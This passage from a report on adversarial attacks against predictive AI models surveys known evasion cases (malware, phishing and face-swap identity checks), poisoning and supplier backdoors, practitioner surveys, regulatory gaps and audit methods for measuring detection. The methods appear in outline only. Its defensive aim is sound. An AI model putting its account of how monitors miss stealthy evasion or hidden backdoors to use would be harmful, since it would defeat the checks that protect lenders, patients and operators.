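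| Palo Alto Networks' detector for malware traffic | The company's own researchers | Altered samples and adjusted them after querying a model |
| Remote identity checks for new customers | A test team at iProov | Fed face-swapped images into the check through virtual camera software |

ATLAS labels the ID.me fraud an incident, but PromptRiskDB labels both *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* as an "exercise". The second entry covers the Palo Alto Networks test, which was closer to a laboratory experiment because the researchers attacked a model they had built to resemble the one in the company's product. Vassilev and colleagues say that the Cylance, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

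The identity-check demonstration is the most recent of the four and the most relevant to banks, which must verify new customers. Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that it took place in a test environment. iProov (2025) calls the weakness critical and says it exposes users worldwide, but the company sells identity verification and benefits if banks worry about the weakness.

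### The four sectors

None of the criminal cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involves a credit, diagnostic or maintenance model. The closest evidence in finance is the ID.me fraud and the six altered transactions that Cartella's group got past a commercial fraud detector. The closest evidence in medicine is a test in which Mirsky's group, with a hospital's permission, intercepted a scan of a dummy. The attacks on maintenance models took place only in experiments with simulated or recorded sensor data.

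Network security has more cases, but they concern phishing pages, spam and malware files, and none involves an intrusion detector.

### The case that attackers prefer simpler means

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples as of early 2023. Their explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and blurring a logo is easier than computing a gradient.

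A 2021 contest shows that skilled people can evade a model without computing gradients. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team was the first. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but that number is a poor guide to how much time people spent on it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

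Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block attacks that rely on many queries. The result does not appear immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

Attackers may also not need to fool a model if an organisation's ordinary security is weak. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to organisations that had not followed established security and privacy practice.

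The phishing study is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. If an attack made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page never reached an analyst or the researchers, and an attacker who used gradients would aim for that result. One would expect to find crude, partly successful edits among the uncertain pages whatever else attackers were doing. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A random sample of the pages that the detector confidently passed would be a better test.

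Attackers who don't use gradients may still evade predictive models, for example by cropping an image to fool a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients and considers one who instead tries random changes and keeps those that work best.

### The case that attacks go unnoticed or unreported

Victims may miss an attack or mistake it for an ordinary error. A company that does recognise an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and until recently it had no obvious place to report one. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, point out that nobody had proposed a system for collecting AI security incidents, although collecting AI safety incidents was about to become a legal requirement.

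Many organisations also seem to have been poorly prepared to notice attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

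### What practitioners say they have seen

Surveys can reveal attacks that never became public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows.

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
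| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack unrelated to machine learning, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 |

Only five participants (3.6%) described an attack on a model. As far as the descriptions show, none of the five attacks required gradients. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In another, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

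The same replies show how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant described a model that got worse because a badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate its training data, which looked like poisoning. Without the two doubtful cases, the share of participants who had seen an attack on a model falls to 2.2%. If all nine unclear replies were such attacks, the share would be 10.1%.

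The survey supports both explanations to some extent. Data breaches and other conventional attacks outnumbered attacks on models by two to one, as expected if attackers prefer simpler methods. But the five attacks on models became known only because somebody asked about them, so some attacks go unpublished. The survey could not count attacks that participants had not noticed. It also provides little evidence about particular sectors, since only about seven participants worked in finance or insurance and 18 in healthcare.

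In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the same group asked 271 practitioners what access third parties had to their systems (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Only 4.1% reported the access needed for white-box evasion, and 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible. Grosse and colleagues suggest that such limited access may partly explain why so few incidents are known.

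Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, because 34.6% reported enough access for black-box evasion. But many of these models accept few queries. About 16% of all participants allowed fewer than 100, and most of the published black-box attacks the researchers compared needed at least that many. A similar share of participants set no limit.

The 2023 survey also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack, which could have tested whether attacks go unnoticed. The answers spread evenly around 50, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that they contained too little information to use. Practitioners may not know how likely they are to notice an attack.

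### What an absence of reports implies

Suppose that lenders have run credit models for a total of 1,000 system-years, where one system-year is one model in use for one year, and that nobody has recorded an attack. This does not show that the attack rate is zero. If attacks occur independently at a rate of r per system-year, and a share q of them is recorded, then over N system-years

P(no recorded attack) = e^(−rqN)

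The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is r = 3/(qN).

| Share of attacks recorded | Upper bound per 1,000 system-years |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| Half | 6 |
| One in twenty | 60 |
| One in a hundred | 300 |

Only one attack in twenty could be recorded without anyone being especially careless. This would happen if lenders noticed half of all attacks, recognised half of those as attacks, and reported a fifth of the ones they recognised. These shares are hypothetical, and the surveys do not provide real ones. Nobody has published the number of system-years for credit models either.

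The true rate of attacks could be well below the bound, or even zero, since a rate of zero would also produce an empty record. The bound would be higher if attacks came in clusters, such as one ring attacking many lenders in the same month, because long quiet periods would then be more likely.

The share of attacks that gets recorded probably also differs between kinds of attack. Suppose criminals carry out 100 crude attacks and 100 gradient-based ones, and that each crude attack has a 20% chance of being recorded but each gradient-based attack has only a 1% chance. On average, the record would contain 20 crude attacks and one gradient-based attack, and there would be a 37% chance that it contained no gradient-based attacks. A record of only crude attacks would therefore not be surprising even if half of all attacks were gradient-based.

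The uncertainty matters to a company that is deciding how much to spend on defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one that makes more mistakes on normal cases. If all mistakes cost the same and the robust model costs nothing extra to train, it is worth using only if

loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of cases that are attacks

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Raff and colleagues consider attacks rare enough that most companies should not build robust models, though they accept that a successful fraud can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. By the same calculation, a lender that has identified one application in 10,000 as an attack could give up only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If it has identified only one attack in twenty,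 the true share is one application in 500, and it could give up 0.19 points.

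## Rules and assurance practice

Regulators partly decide how much an organisation spends on defence. Their rules influence its assurance, meaning the tests, documents, audits and monitoring it uses to show that a system is fit for use. How far a set of rules helps against attacks that escape notice depends on whether it requires the organisation to test the model against attacks, use monitoring that can detect them, log inputs and decisions, and report attacks.

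### Which models the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. Most of its security duties apply only to high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

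| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III of the Act lists it |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | Annex III makes an exception for it |
| Intrusion detection | Normally not | Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Diagnosis from scans | Yes, if the device needs an outside assessment | Article 6(1) covers such products |
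| Predictive maintenance | Sometimes | Depends on the product and the model's purpose |

A lender's credit model must meet the Act's security requirements, but a separate model that screens the same applications for fraud does not have to, because the Act makes an exception for fraud detection.

For maintenance models, much depends on whether they count as a "safety component". The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrow the term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. They exclude systems meant solely to optimise performance, make services more efficient or automate tasks, and the provider determines a system's purpose. If a company sells one model to reduce the cost of replacing bearings and another, almost identical, to stop a machine before a bearing fails dangerously, only the second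 has a safety function, although false sensor readings could delay the same repair with either model.

The Omnibus also moved the machinery regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where sector-specific law governs most matters (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). According to the recitals, laws in that section will in time adopt requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Those articles cover logging and cybersecurity, but not monitoring after sale or incident reports.

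The EU's AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In October 2026, the Act therefore did not yet require a lender or a maker of diagnostic software to protect a high-risk model against adversarial examples.

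### What the Act will require

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities and change how the systems work. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not set a detection rate or specify which attacks the provider must test or how much access the attacker should have in those tests.

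Two attackers from earlier examples fit this wording badly. The first is the applicant who overstates her income. She is authorised to fill in the form, and she exploits the lender's failure to ask for a payslip more than any weakness in the model. The second is the hypothetical company that trains a bank's loan model and plants a backdoor in it. If that company sells the system under its own name, it is also responsible for detecting the backdoor.

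A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), in May 2026. It has separate parts on how to prevent, detect and respond to each kind of attack. Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, exercises by teams of mock attackers, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and criteria for passing.

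Following the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which suits images better than loan forms, where a large change can go unnoticed. Its definition of model evasion is broader and does not limit the size of the change.

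DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that after a positive enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and defer comments to the next version. The first edition could therefore keep weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

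The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a general law on the security of digital products. A product that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. It spells out what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so it is unclear whether a lender's system must store every input and score. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although financial institutions follow their own sector's record-keeping rules. Six months would be too short for a lender that wanted to re-examine the application for a loan that defaulted in its second year. The standards bodies released a separate draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's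 *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the same month as the cybersecurity draft.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. It does not set the smallest change that this monitoring must detect. A lender could therefore have a complete monitoring plan based on the population stability index and still miss 20 false applications among 10,000 loans.

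Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. For AI in medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system.

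The reporting duty depends on harm, whatever caused it. If an attacker obtained a few loans with false incomes, the lender would lose money, but the incident might not count as serious. If the lender discovered a failed attempt, it would have no serious harm to report.

### Bank supervisors and model risk

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. Its central idea was independent validation. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval checked its design, compared its outputs with real outcomes and reviewed how it performed in use. They also needed enough expertise and authority to get the model changed.

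On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

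The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main parts of validation but puts less weight on reporting lines, because the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents that, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limits, for example by restricting its use.

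The guidance mentions neither attackers nor tampering. A validator could try attacks when reviewing the quality of the model's inputs, but could also follow the guidance closely without trying any. Comparing predictions with actual defaults is also a weak way to detect a small attack, as the earlier example of 20 false applications showed.

The guidance's definition of a model leaves another gap because it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical theory behind it. A lender's rule that compares stated income with a payslip would probably fall outside the guidance, even though it may catch a false application that the model cannot.

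The guidance recommends that a bank using a model from an outside supplier understand its design and development data and monitor its results. It accepts that the supplier may withhold code, data or methods. These measures would not expose a well-hidden backdoor.

Other American rules cover part of what the guidance leaves out. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That is one month longer than the two-year period over which FICO scores predict delinquency. A lender that deleted applications as soon as the rule allowed would therefore have about a month to re-examine loans that defaulted near the end of the two years. The rule also does not clearly require the lender to keep the version of the model it used.

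A rule the three agencies adopted in 2021 requires banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their business or is likely to. A few false loan applications would not cause such disruption. Banks must also file suspicious activity reports on many suspected frauds, including false statements on loan applications, but these reports are confidential. A bank can therefore meet its duty to report an attack without disclosing it publicly.

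The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the European Union, which must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA requires financial firms to detect unusual activity in their computer systems, record incidents and report major ones. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo a penetration test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. This comes closer to testing detection than anything in the American guidance. But DORA concerns computer systems in general, so testers can focus on stolen passwords and never try to mislead the credit model. An overstated income on a genuine form would probably not count as an incident, because it does not compromise the bank's systems.

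### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches attacks on diagnostic models mainly through device security. Since 2023, American law has required makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after sale. Under the FDA's cybersecurity guidance of June 2025, the documents a maker submits before sale should include a threat analysis and security test results, and devices should detect and log security events. A device could meet these recommendations with strong passwords and encrypted connections and still misread a scan that someone altered before the device received it.

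The FDA addressed AI more directly in draft guidance published in January 2025. The 67-page document covers a device's whole life, from development to management after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Its cybersecurity section includes poisoning and evasion among the threats a maker should consider.

The FDA placed the final version on its "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. According to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the agency intended to publish B-list documents only as resources permitted, after its priority documents. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

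Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. If an attacker removed a tumour from a scan in the hospital's archive, the model could correctly find no tumour in the altered image. Because the model worked as designed, the manufacturer might conclude that it had not malfunctioned. The manufacturer might have to report the harm if the patient's cancer worsened, but only if somebody connected it with the device.

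### NIST's controls for predictive AI

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular purpose. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI. Its two use cases are predictive maintenance and the screening of job applicants. The outline assumes that the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" baseline of ordinary security controls. The controls it describes in detail include the following.

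| Control | What the outline adds for predictive AI | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Developers keep track of threats to the model, its data and its tools | No |
| Quality metrics | Benchmarks can include resilience against known attacks, and a model that fails the organisation's metrics should not go into use | No |
| Impact analysis | The organisation checks whether a small change in configuration alters the model's behaviour | Yes |
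| Vulnerability scanning | The organisation repeats scans at deployment, after significant changes and at set intervals | Yes |
| Prevention of data theft | Tests can look for ways to extract information about the model or its training data | No |
| Real-time monitoring | Automated tools look for poisoning and evasion and alert staff | Yes |

This is the only one of these regimes that describes monitoring for poisoning and evasion as a separate task. But the outline gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or time limit, and leaves alert thresholds to the organisation. It suggests looking for activity outside established limits. A hidden attack on a plant's sensors keeps the alarm rate normal, so a maintenance team could follow that advice and still miss the attack.

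NIST also proposes to include event logging, penetration tests, input validation and records of where components came from. The outline does not add a duty to report incidents, because the baseline already covers reporting.

NIST planned to release a full draft for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, following the executive order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The project page still offered the January outline for download and listed no later draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is broader and covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. It was also a preliminary draft.

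In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The principles recommend human oversight and a safe way for a plant to keep running if the AI fails. Like the overlay, they do not bind private companies.

### The answers compared

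| Regime | Test against attacks? | Monitoring able to notice one? | Log inputs and decisions? | Report an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience required, but no particular test | Measures to detect attacks where appropriate, with no set detection rate | Events, not clearly every input and decision | Only if it causes serious harm |
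| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Not mentioned | Performance only | Not mentioned, but Regulation B requires stored applications | Not mentioned, but separate rules cover serious disruption and suspected fraud |
| DORA, EU financial firms | Penetration tests for selected firms, not specifically of models | Unusual activity in computer systems | Incidents | Major incidents |
| FDA, medical devices | Security tests recommended, and AI threats covered in the 2025 draft | A plan for finding weaknesses required | Logs of security events recommended | Only if linked to harm or a dangerous malfunction |
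| NIST outline for predictive AI | Recommended | Recommended, including for poisoning and evasion | Event logging proposed | Left to the ordinary baseline |

None of the five requires an organisation to show what share of attacks its monitoring would detect, so a bank, hospital or plant could meet all the requirements that apply to it without knowing that share.

### What an assurance file can establish

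An organisation usually collects its evidence in an assurance file, which might contain test results, validation reports, monitoring plans and incident records. The most such a file can show about attacks is how a particular version of the model performed on a particular date against named attacks by testers with stated access.

How robust a model appears can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. In the Lending Club study, the transformer trained on FGSM examples flagged nearly all defaulters under FGSM, but only about two thirds under the other attacks. A file that included only the first result would be accurate but misleading. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing with a single attack overstates resilience, and they support using several as part of a lender's oversight of its models. They also point out that ordinary validation can miss attacks because it assumes that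 test cases resemble past ones.

The file should state what the testers knew and how hard they tried. If 300 independent attacks of the same kind all fail, the success rate of such attacks is below 1% with 95% confidence. But 300 failed random changes to a loan form are weak evidence about an attacker who can calculate which change will work. The result would be more convincing if the testers had known the model's weights and the lender's checks, and had revised their attacks after each failure.

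The date of a test matters because both the model and the attacks change. If the lender retrains the model in June, a test from March describes a model no longer in use. The lender can record a hash of the tested weights so that an auditor can check whether the model in use is the one that was tested. A new attack can make a result out of date even if the weights have not changed. The NIST outline schedules vulnerability scans at set intervals and after significant changes, and the same schedule would suit tests against attacks.

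An assurance file can't establish that a supplier's model has no backdoor, for the reasons given earlier, and an incident log may be empty only because nobody noticed an attack. Documents show what staff are supposed to do when an alarm goes off, but not what they actually do.

### Testing detection with known cases

Auditors could measure detection directly by inserting manipulated cases and counting how many the organisation notices. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners spot them. At a bank, such a test would suit internal audit, whose role under SR 26-2 is generally to judge whether the bank's practices work, not to repeat the validation.

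Suppose an auditor submits 60 loan applications with overstated incomes over a year, mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. The results might look like this.

| Stage | Applications that reached it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lender receives the application | 60 | 100% |
| A rule or program flags it | 45 | 75% |
| A loan officer investigates | 30 | 50% |
| The officer recognises a false income | 12 | 20% |
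| The officer reports suspected fraud | 6 | 10% |

A test of the software alone would show a detection rate of 75%, but the fraud team would hear about only one false application in ten. More false applications are missed during the investigations than at any other stage. Officers looked into 30 and recognised only 12 as false, so they may need payslips more than another detection program. If many lenders ran such tests, the results could provide the shares missing from the earlier calculation about unreported attacks, at least for attacks like the inserted ones.

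With 60 cases, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about 63% to 84% for the software and 5% to 20% for reports to the fraud team. If a check caught all of 30 inserted cases, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such cases. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the check would have to catch all of about 300.

The auditor must also measure false alarms. If the software flagged 2,000 of the 20,000 ordinary applications, its false-alarm rate would be about 10%. This slightly overstates the true rate if some of the flagged applications were real frauds. The auditor should also record how long each detection took, since an alarm raised after the lender has paid out cannot prevent the loss.

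Staff should not know which cases are tests or when they will arrive. The experiments with radiologists showed that people are more likely to notice fakes after a warning. Management can tell staff that tests take place during the year without giving details, and a few named managers can approve each test in advance. Before each test, the auditor should give an independent person a sealed list of the inserted cases. The list lets the organisation stop the test safely and prevents an insider from later passing off a real attack as part of it.

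The agreed conditions also have to prevent harm, and these differ between sectors.

- **Lending:** The lender stops each test application before it pays out any money or sends anything to a credit bureau.
- **Network security:** A harmless program on a company laptop sends invented customer records to a server that the company controls.
- **Medical imaging:** The hospital adds altered scans under invented patient names and removes them before anyone acts on the results. No real patient's record changes.
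- **Maintenance:** The plant plays altered sensor recordings into a copy of its monitoring system, so the false readings never reach the machine's controls.

After the audit, the organisation must remove the inserted cases from its training data and performance statistics. Otherwise, those cases could poison the next version of the model.

The results apply only to attacks similar to those the auditor inserted. An auditor who inserts crude overstatements of income may find a high detection rate, while a careful applicant still gets through. Inserting attacks of varying difficulty, such as incomes overstated by 5%, 20% and 50%, would show where detection starts to fail.

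Auditors can test checks for data poisoning by adding known false records to a copy of the training data and seeing whether the data team finds them. They can test inspections of purchased models by mixing clean models with ones that contain known backdoors, then counting correct detections and false alarms. A good score would show that the inspectors recognise those backdoors, but not that they would find one designed to pass inspection.
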